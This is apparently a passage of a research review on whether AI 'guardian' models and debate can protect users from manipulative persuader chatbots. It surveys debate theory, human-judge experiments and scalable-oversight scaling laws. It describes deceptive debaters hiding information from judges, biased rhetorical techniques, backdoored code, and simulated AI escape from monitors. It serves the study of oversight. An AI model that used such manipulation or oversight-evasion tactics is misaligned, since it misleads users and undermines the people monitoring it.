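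The broker's fund from earlier has four facts in its favour and six against it. Suppose all ten are independent and carry equal weight, and the user starts undecided. With three turns each, the chatbot and the guardian reveal three facts on each side, and the user remains undecided. With six turns each, the chatbot runs out of relevant facts after its fourth turn, the guardian reveals all six of its facts, and the user correctly concludes that the fund is poor. This assumes the guardian knows all six unfavourable facts. If it can find only two, the user in the three-turn debate hears three facts for the fund and two against, and leans towards buying it even though neither side has lied.

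Some questions favour one side regardless of skill. If a claim is true only when eight separate conditions hold, the honest side has to establish all eight, while the dishonest side only has to avoid helping with any of them. A debater can also waste the other's turns. For example, the chatbot might mention that a rival fund is under investigation, and the guardian would have to explain that the investigation was routine and is now over. If one misleading remark takes three replies to answer, a guardian limited to a short note after each message will soon fall behind.

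Kovařík and Carey also expect stronger debaters to win from positions that favour their opponents, as strong players do in Go. They don't prove this, but it is reasonable to expect it in ordinary conversations, which lack the rules that protect the honest side in the theorems. They suggest checking whether the verdict depends on who speaks last. If it does, the verdict is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. A guardian usually has the last word, because it sends its note after the chatbot's message and just before the user replies. This helps users when the guardian is right and harms them when it is wrong.

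### Persuasion that fits none of the models

A persuader can give a correct answer and still steer the user. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debater that wants to win honestly but also pursues a hidden aim. The debater can advance that aim by choosing which true claims to make, how to frame them and in what order to reveal them.

In the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgements, a debater can provably pass the judge information about an unrelated question without losing. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the debater's estimates, so the debater can shift each estimate slightly in the same direction. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a user who asks which of two funds is cheaper might get the right answer, with examples that all make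 keeping money in a savings account seem foolish. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist across many rounds, which makes the strategy harder to use but gives the judge more work.

Any method that looks for a false step also fails against omission. The original debate game works better here because the other side can supply what is missing, as Alice did with the passport. Barnes and Christiano also encountered debaters whose claims were each correct but misleading together. They added a separate question about which answer the claims support, so the honest side could challenge the overall impression. Both solutions work only if the honest side knows enough to notice what is missing.

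Guilt and flattery don't fit the theorems either, because they aren't steps in an argument. The theorems treat the judge as a fixed procedure that gives the same answers, or at least the same range of answers, however the debaters speak to it. Real users can become tired, flustered or fond of the chatbot. Irving and colleagues hope that short statements will make this kind of manipulation difficult, and that the other debater can win by pointing it out. Pointing out manipulation is close to what a guardian does, but their proof doesn't cover either hope.

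The theorems are even less useful when persuasion changes what someone wants. They define the right answer as the one people would reach if they could examine every step. If months of conversation with a chatbot have made a user care less about their friends, a debate about whether to move abroad would start from the user's current values. Both sides could argue honestly and the user could judge every step correctly, but the verdict would still reflect a preference that the chatbot gave them.

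## Do people judge better when a second AI argues back?

In experiments with people, a second AI system that argues back usually helps the judge find the right answer. It helps more when it can show evidence the judge trusts. People still give some credit to arguments that are merely well presented, whereas theorems about debate treat the judge as a reliable procedure.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, like a user alone with the broker's chatbot. Debate adds an equally capable opponent that defends the other answer, so the judge is like a user whose guardian is as capable as the persuader. The results therefore suggest what such a guardian could achieve, but provide little evidence about a weaker one.

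The comparison is imperfect in two other ways. A judge knows that one debater is wrong, whereas a user may have no reason to suspect the chatbot. Researchers also have the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time, so average consultancy scores combine results from honest and dishonest advisers.

### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

Early experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote convincing explanations for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Seeing both explanations didn't help people who hadn't read the full text choose the right answer. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by most of the same team, added a round of counter-arguments.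 People still scored about the same whether or not they saw any arguments.

Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had the whole story and could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. They answered correctly 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with a single consultant, even though the consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn.

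A user facing a manipulative chatbot is like a judge with a dishonest consultant. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters, who faced an opponent, won only 16% of the time. That is a reduction of more than half, about the same proportion as the weaker guardian achieved in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment.

Adding an opponent may also have made judges slightly less likely to believe honest advice. Judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest consultants and 74% on average, which implies they were right roughly 88% of the time with honest ones. In debates, they were right 84% of the time. The study is too small to establish a four-point difference, but we would expect a drop if an opponent sometimes talks people out of good advice.

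When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. Its arguments for wrong answers also usually failed to convince judges even without an opponent, so an opponent couldn't add much. Judges who questioned it alone were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one.

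Within a year, AI debaters were good enough that adding an opponent helped judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of story. It drafted each argument 16 times, and a model picked the most persuasive draft. The 21 human judges were right 78% of the time with one AI adviser and 88% with two arguing opposite sides. People without any help were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

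Human judges did worse when Khan and colleagues used less persuasive models as debaters. In further tests with a model as judge, accuracy rose when debaters were more persuasive but fell when consultants were. But in the debates that measured accuracy, each model argued against a copy of itself, so both sides improved together. If only the persuader improves, the user may not benefit.

### Why the quotes mattered

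Both positive results come from debates in which the two sides could quote a hidden text and the judge could trust the quotes. If a debater claimed that a character had left the planet, the opponent could quote the sentence showing he was at home. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes helped model judges. The judges' accuracy dropped when debaters could only argue, and was highest when they could only quote. They warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

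Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every exchange in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotes, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question.

A guardian that has the fund's fee schedule can play the same role as the honest debater. If it has only the chat transcript, it can quote the chatbot's words but has no independent evidence to challenge them. Failure to find the best evidence is a particular worry with weaker guardians. Even GPT-4 Turbo, arguing against an equally capable model, often missed the best passage in a short story, and a less capable model would probably miss more in a 60-page prospectus.

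### Debates with no text to quote

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden text. Their study had 507 human participants and covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and 3D-printed organs. For each question, they wrote one true and one false statement. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

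Participants first reported what they believed about the topic in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. After that, they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, or questioned a single copy defending one of the statements. Finally, they chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

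Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who talked to a single adviser, 16 switched to the truth and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Even so, their average confidence rose more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

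The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. People who read a debate happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. With groups this small, the difference between the final scores of 58% and 49% could also be luck. But Carro and colleagues also showed debates to people who went on to discuss them with others. Adding those people brings the total to 324, and their accuracy before any discussion rose from 48% to 59%. A gain of about ten points is a better estimate and is very unlikely to be chance.

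Results for human judges in the three studies look like this:

| Study | Who argued | Could they quote a hidden text? | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 49% | 58% |

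The rows use different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect low scores like those in the last row when judges can rely only on what the debaters tell them. In the supersonic debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde couldn't tell which side was making things up.

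Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question. Some participants, for instance, read about the flight ban and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. Of these 89 people, 58.4% answered correctly, almost the same share as among those who answered the debated question. But the sample is too small to show clearly that this is better than guessing.

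### People who start with the wrong belief

A guardian is most useful to someone the persuader has already partly convinced. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, people who started with a false general belief improved the most. They chose the true statement 44% of the time, up from 20%, but still chose the false one more often than not. People who started with a true general belief improved from 62% to 70%.

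Those were obscure topics on which few people have firm opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy among people sought out for their strong and conflicting prior beliefs. They judged COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, and they too became more accurate. According to Carro and colleagues, the gains were smaller than in their own study, where people had started out less accurate. A guardian can therefore still influence a user who holds a strong opinion, though probably less.

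### Asking more than one person

Pooling several people's verdicts improved accuracy in both recent studies that tried it. Carro and colleagues afterward put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate. When they gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In Khan and colleagues' study, combining six judges' answers by confidence raised accuracy from 88% to as much as 98%.

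Discussion didn't have the same effect. When Carro and colleagues let small groups talk for three to ten minutes after a debate, accuracy stayed almost the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Talking with two AI systems, one on each side, didn't significantly improve accuracy either. So someone about to invest their savings might benefit from showing the chatbot's pitch and the guardian's notes to two friends and asking each for a judgment before the friends talk to each other.

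Voting often fails to correct a mistake that most of a group shares. When most members began with the false general belief, even the confidence-weighted vote was right only 44% of the time.

### When a weaker model is the judge

A user might prefer to leave the verdict to another AI system. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates, and most didn't benefit. When the models could use what they already knew, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing.

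That last result is surprising because Gemma 3 4B was among the best guardians in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations. Noticing that a sales pitch uses false urgency is evidently a different task from deciding which of two fluent arguments about nuclear fusion is true. But this small model was more accurate before reading the debate than the human judges were after reading one. On factual questions, a weak guardian might therefore help most by giving its own answer before it reads the persuader's case.

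Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The judge models had probably seen many of the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. To test judges whose beliefs might need correcting, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%) and GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%), but not GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

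Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. When every panel member was a copy of the same model, members tended to switch to the majority's answer during discussion. In panels of three, outnumbered members switched 26% of the time when they were right, compared with 18% when they were wrong. In panels of different models, outnumbered members switched more often when they were wrong, and discussion made seven-member panels more accurate. A user who wants a second opinion on the guardian's advice should therefore ask a different model rather than another copy of the same one.

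### Rhetoric that helps whoever uses it

The studies above don't show whether people follow the better argument or the more skillful presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose a suspect. They received a 50-cent bonus if they chose correctly.

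The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts it presented at the start, so that they frame everything later.
- **Verbosity:** the debater adds a further reason and more detail in support of the same conclusion.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- **Fallacies:** the debater reasons badly in a persuasive way, for example by attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.

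The researchers gave each technique to the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. On average, using a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Moving a technique from one side to the other therefore changed verdicts by about twice as much, or 17 points. The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a technique and 50% when its opponent did.

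No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7 points for fallacies and jargon to 11 for verbosity, each based on about 75 people, so the study can't show which techniques work or whether some work better than others. The verbosity estimate is also hard to interpret because the longer version contained an extra reason backed by facts from the story, and someone who finds two reasons more convincing than one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

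The average may overstate how well such rhetoric usually works, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. They showed each debate to six models and rewrote it until at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed the other way. The study is therefore a poor guide to everyday rhetoric but a better one to a determined persuader, which could test its drafts on a few cheap models in the same way and send the one that worked.

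The effect also depended on which speaker used a technique. In the four debates where neither did, the first speaker won 71% of the time. Its win rate didn't rise when it used a technique, but dropped sharply when the second speaker used one. Only 72 people judged the debates without a technique, so this difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat 8.6 points as a fixed advantage from slick presentation.

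### Could people tell?

Judges were poor at noticing the techniques. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30% identified the side that had used a technique, and 11% identified the technique as well. People who had said they were familiar with a technique were just as likely as others to choose the side that used it.

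People who correctly identified the biased side were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Recognising the technique may have protected them. But the researchers asked about bias only after the vote, so these people may have already rejected that side's case and been more willing to call it biased. They were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

The judges who felt most certain in Liu and colleagues' study were right less than half the time. This conflicts with the earlier results, in which confident verdicts were more accurate. Accuracy rose to 94% when Khan and colleagues counted only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, and Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement of the same kind, from 61% to 74%. Confidence may be a useful sign of accuracy when the debaters can produce decisive evidence, but not when both sides are interpreting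 the same ambiguous clues.

What people paid attention to may matter more. In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bed during a party. One side accuses a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel with large coat pockets. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 correctly chose the guest, compared with four of the 16 who gave other reasons. Across all four stories, people who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, but most of those who relied on physical evidence had read the two easier stories.

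Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, even though speaking second also gave it the last word. Each story had a fixed speaking order, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could simply mean that the first two mysteries were easier to solve. If speaking order did cause the difference, a guardian could be at a disadvantage, because it normally comments after the persuader.

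### Rebuttal and presentation together

The two 2026 studies are reasonably consistent with each other. An equally capable opponent helps people judge better, by about ten points when neither side can produce trusted evidence. Presentation still affects verdicts when an opponent can reply, by roughly nine points in debates designed to bring out the effect. We can't subtract one figure from the other, because the questions and participants differ and Liu and colleagues had no group that heard only one side. But the figures are similar enough that a persuader with good rhetoric could plausibly undo much of the benefit of an ordinary rebuttal.

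A guardian might do better than the opponents in those debates, because those opponents never responded to the techniques. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged, so an honest debater could dispute the case against the innocent suspect but couldn't point out that its opponent had distorted its position or phrased a guess in forensic language. Pointing out such techniques is a large part of a guardian's job. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, tags identifying the chatbot's tactic and motive removed most of its influence, though the tags relied on the chatbot's own record of what it was doing.

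The guardian also has disadvantages that the debaters didn't. Researchers gave both debaters about the same space, but a chatbot can write 300 words in reply to every question while the guardian sends two sentences. Rhetorical techniques worked for honest and dishonest debaters alike, so a guardian could use them too, but users who learn to follow whichever adviser sounds more impressive will be easier for the next persuader to fool.

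The weaker guardian in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment lowered the persuader's success by 35 points, much more than an equally capable opponent raised accuracy in any of these debates. This is partly because their persuader always tried to mislead, while the averages for consultancy include honest advisers. The persuader also could not reply to the guardian. In at least two of the tasks, the guardian could point to something the user could check, such as a fund's expected value. Carro and colleagues' participants couldn't check whether Concorde had ever carried a passenger, though most users could do so in seconds if the guardian told them what to look up.

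## How does protection change as the capability gap widens?

In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, weak guardians protected users almost as well as strong ones, but most of the capability gaps between guardian and persuader were modest. If the gap widens, protection could decline gradually, or hold at first and then collapse. It could also depend on something other than the overall gap.

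A direct test would keep the guardian and users the same while using increasingly strong persuaders. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from games in which weaker models try to catch stronger ones, and from experiments with judges weaker than the models they judge.

### Rating each side separately

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer beats a stronger opponent. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning. For an overseer rated *G* and an opponent rated *H*:

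chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

The formula gives the overseer a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, about 24% when it is 200 points behind, about 9% at 400 points behind, and about 1% at 800. Its chance falls gradually as the gap widens.

The formula uses each side's skill at the particular game, which isn't the same as general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that this skill stays low and flat until a model reaches some minimum level of general ability. It then rises linearly with general ability until the model plays as well as the game allows.

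They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once a model has worked this out, it doesn't matter how much cleverer its opponent is. The models' results roughly followed the expected pattern, with a plateau at each end.

Engels and colleagues then tested up to 14 models in four games that are more like real oversight. In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who try to identify that player through discussion and vote the suspect out. Debate follows the usual set-up, with a third model as the judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from its developer, another plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a narrator model decides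 what happens. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

| Game | Which side gained more from general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a gap of 400 points in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The players looking for the culprit | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The model hiding the flaw | 10.0% |
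| Wargames | The monitor | 9.4% |

The success rate for Debate is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so at this gap the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The rates for the other games are much lower, but players who acted at random would almost never win those games. Mafia is closer to a guardian's situation, because the deceiver talks to the players who are trying to catch it, and the overseers in that game succeed less than one time in seven.

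All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap Engels and colleagues could observe was 274 points. To estimate results for a 400-point gap, they extended their fitted straight lines and assumed that neither side would hit its upper plateau.

The slopes of those lines are more encouraging. In three of the four games, general ability improved the overseer's play more than its opponent's. Backdoor Code was the exception, but stronger models did better there only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. If manipulation is similar, a more capable persuader may be more competent at manipulating users without being harder to catch.

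The overseer's steeper slope helps a user only if they upgrade the guardian. A user who keeps the same guardian while persuaders improve faces the full increase in the persuaders' ability with no improvement in the guardian. They would lose little protection in Debate and Wargames, because the overseen side's rating hardly changed with general ability, but they would lose more in Mafia.

### Chains of overseers

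The success rates in the table already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, so a single overseer facing the whole 400-point gap could at best match these rates. The rates fall further when the final system is stronger.

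A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose skill rises point for point with general ability, and neither side has an advantage when their abilities are equal. A single step across 400 points then succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time, so the chain does worse than the single step.

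If the game favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer is effectively 200 points ahead at each, so it wins each step 76% of the time and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. A third step lowers the chain's success rate to 56%. Intermediate overseers therefore help only if the task already favours the overseer.

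In a chain, a small trusted model would vet a larger one, which would then act as the user's guardian. The vetting would have to happen before the user talks to the persuader, and a mistake could leave the user with a guardian that works for someone else.

### What a weak judge needs from a critic

Early research on weak judges had mixed results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended debate experiments from reading comprehension to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers picked the consultant's answer at random. But according to Carro and colleagues' summary, judges with debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered alone, unless the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. A user who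 can see the same text as the AI systems might therefore do just as well to ignore both of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for a condition that predicts when a second AI system helps. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison setup, the judge saw the answer and its defence but no critic. Because the critic could agree, it was more like a guardian, which can stay silent, than a debater, who has to attack whatever the other side says.

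The researchers tested five pairings of models on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles. They scored judges out of 100, giving equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a judge that accepted everything would score badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Change in score with a critic | How often the judge checked, without and with a critic |
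|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% and 53% |

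The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the changes in the last two are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points, which is probably the safer estimate.

The difference in general ability doesn't explain the results. Among the programming pairings, the critic helped in one where the stronger model's solve rate was 9 points higher than the judge's, but not in the other two, where the differences were 9 and 13 points. It also wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

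In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was either no better or so slightly better that the difference could be chance. Judges in the successful pairings treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, for example by running through a suggested counterexample. In the other pairings, they often just summarised what each side had said and stopped checking for themselves. The smaller gpt-oss model checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

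Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be the better checker and the judge has to test the critic's claims. But both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each matters. The successful pairings also included the most capable models. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat the rule as a hypothesis.

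When a critic did help, one message was enough. Removing all later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while rejecting correct ones about as often as before. This is encouraging for guardians because they usually get only one short note per message.

The judges who benefited scored within three points of the critic, in effect adopting its judgement. If users do the same, the guardian's ability to check limits how well they can do.

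A guardian must be better than the user at checking claims, but it doesn't have to outperform the persuader. A small model that knows what an exit charge is can help someone who has never heard of one, even if the model could never sell a fund itself. The same model may not be able to help a retired fund manager. A guardian also doesn't need to be more capable than the user overall, since Wachowiak and colleagues' weakest guardians were the same models as the users they protected.

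However, the critic in this experiment was the same model it checked, so the two were equally capable. The results suggest what a guardian has to do but provide no evidence that a weaker one can do it. The wrong answers were also unintentional, whereas a persuader can choose the false claims that a guardian is least likely to catch, which makes the first condition harder to meet.

### When both sides are beyond the judge

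A very weak judge may gain nothing from a debate between stronger models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Alone, the judges answered 20% correctly. After a debate they were right 49% of the time, about the same as picking between the two answers at random. They did better, at 57%, when they read two separate explanations with no exchange between the models.

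The best format, at 62% accuracy, had the two models look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds if persuaded. This helped the weakest judge most, while stronger judges did slightly better with an ordinary debate. But the judge contributed very little, because the models nearly always reached agreement and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Simply trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have given the right answer 65% of the time.

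Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, so their format offers little protection against a persuader. A broker's chatbot has no reason to concede, and a cooperative guardian might agree with it.

Arguments can still help when the gap is very wide. Carro and colleagues think the gap between debater and judge in their experiments was largest when the judges were people or small open models. Debates still helped the people, who lacked the relevant facts, but all three small models became less accurate. A guardian could therefore help users by giving them a missing fact, even when neither the guardian nor the users can argue as well as the persuader.

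### Do more capable models persuade better?

A gap in general ability matters less if that ability doesn't make a model more persuasive. An early test suggested it mostly doesn't. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages about American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their remaining advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. This is a little like Backdoor Code, where the stronger models' backdoors worked more often.

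Model size mattered more in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions, measured on a 100-point scale. If that trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would move opinions about three points further.

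Other parts of a model's training can easily outweigh the effect of computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. On the trend above, a difference that large would require roughly 160 times as much computing power. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both probably much larger.

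A small model can also become as persuasive as a larger one. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write at least 12 versions of each reply and send the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o. The operator would still need a capable model, because a version of GPT-4o chose the replies. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that larger models were generally more persuasive, but that targeted training closed much of the gap.

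Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A guardian with access to the facts therefore has more false claims to catch, so some ways of building a stronger persuader may make the guardian's task easier.

Newer models are clearly effective persuaders, but more capable models are not always more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In the first of two experiments, talking to a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive. Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high on a very hard general exam as a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier.

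Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the models' strength to recent gains in general capability, partly because a similar earlier study with an older model found no advantage over human campaign material. The difference between the studies is suggestive, but they didn't vary capability while holding everything else constant. The chatbot also wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, whereas the video lasted no more than a minute, so we can learn little from comparing them about why the chatbots did better.

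How persuasive a model appears also depends heavily on the test. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. With one unreliable test excluded, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

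Most of the tests of rational persuasion ranked generally capable models higher, but two of the three reliable tests of manipulation didn't. This is partly because capable models often refused manipulative tasks, which counted as failures to persuade. A broker would use a model that didn't refuse, so these rankings may understate what a capable and willing manipulator could do. The difference between rational persuasion and manipulation is a tentative finding, because there were few tests and most used simulated listeners or automated judges.

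If extra capability mainly helps a model present more facts and arguments, the guardian has more to check, though each item may be no harder to check. The contest between AI systems and expert debaters is consistent with this. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of checkable claims in each conversation, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between the AI systems and the human persuaders.

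### When one model argues with another

In contests between models, the outcome often seems to depend more on the listener than on the persuader. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) had models try to change one another's decisions in morally ambiguous situations. The models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The two most easily persuaded, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed their decisions in almost half the cases. Persuasion mostly failed when the right choice was clear.

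A larger listener isn't always harder to persuade. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes. The listener with 7 billion parameters changed its beliefs more than the one with 1.8 billion, while the one with 14 billion hardly changed its beliefs, whatever the size of the persuader. That looks like a threshold, but the evidence comes from a single family of older models. A listener whose beliefs never change would also ignore good arguments.

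General ability doesn't guarantee resistance to persuasion. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o was the most resistant of nine models to misleading arguments about difficult exam questions, yet after three rounds it kept its correct answer only 27% of the time. Most of the decline came in the first round. *Persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a Maritaca AI study, found that stronger models were better at overcoming another model's refusals, but that the target model's generation mattered more than its size.

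Models can also give way whether or not they are right. Jiang and colleagues recorded what each model did after reading the other's argument in their cooperative format. By their figures, GPT-4o dropped its answer 86% of the time when it had been right and 87% when it had been wrong. Kimi K2 was more selective, switching 27% of the time when right and 48% when wrong. The researchers had told the models to be willing to change their minds, which partly explains the high rates.

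These results apply most directly to AI agents that make decisions for a user. The persuader isn't addressing the guardian, and models can often recognise bad advice that they would have followed themselves. But a guardian might not resist persuasion if it talked with the persuader directly. If the two talked until they agreed, the user could lose the only independent opinion.

### Gradual decline or sudden drop

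The Elo formula can also show how the three abilities might interact. Suppose a guardian is rated 200 points above the user at spotting manipulation, and a persuader's rating measures how well it hides manipulation. These invented ratings illustrate how protection could change as the persuader improves.

| Persuader's rating compared with the guardian's | Guardian catches | User alone catches | Difference the guardian makes |
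|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points lower | 76% | 50% | 26 points |
| Equal | 50% | 24% | 26 points |
| 200 points higher | 24% | 9% | 15 points |
| 400 points higher | 9% | 3% | 6 points |
| 800 points higher | 1% | 0.3% | Under 1 point |

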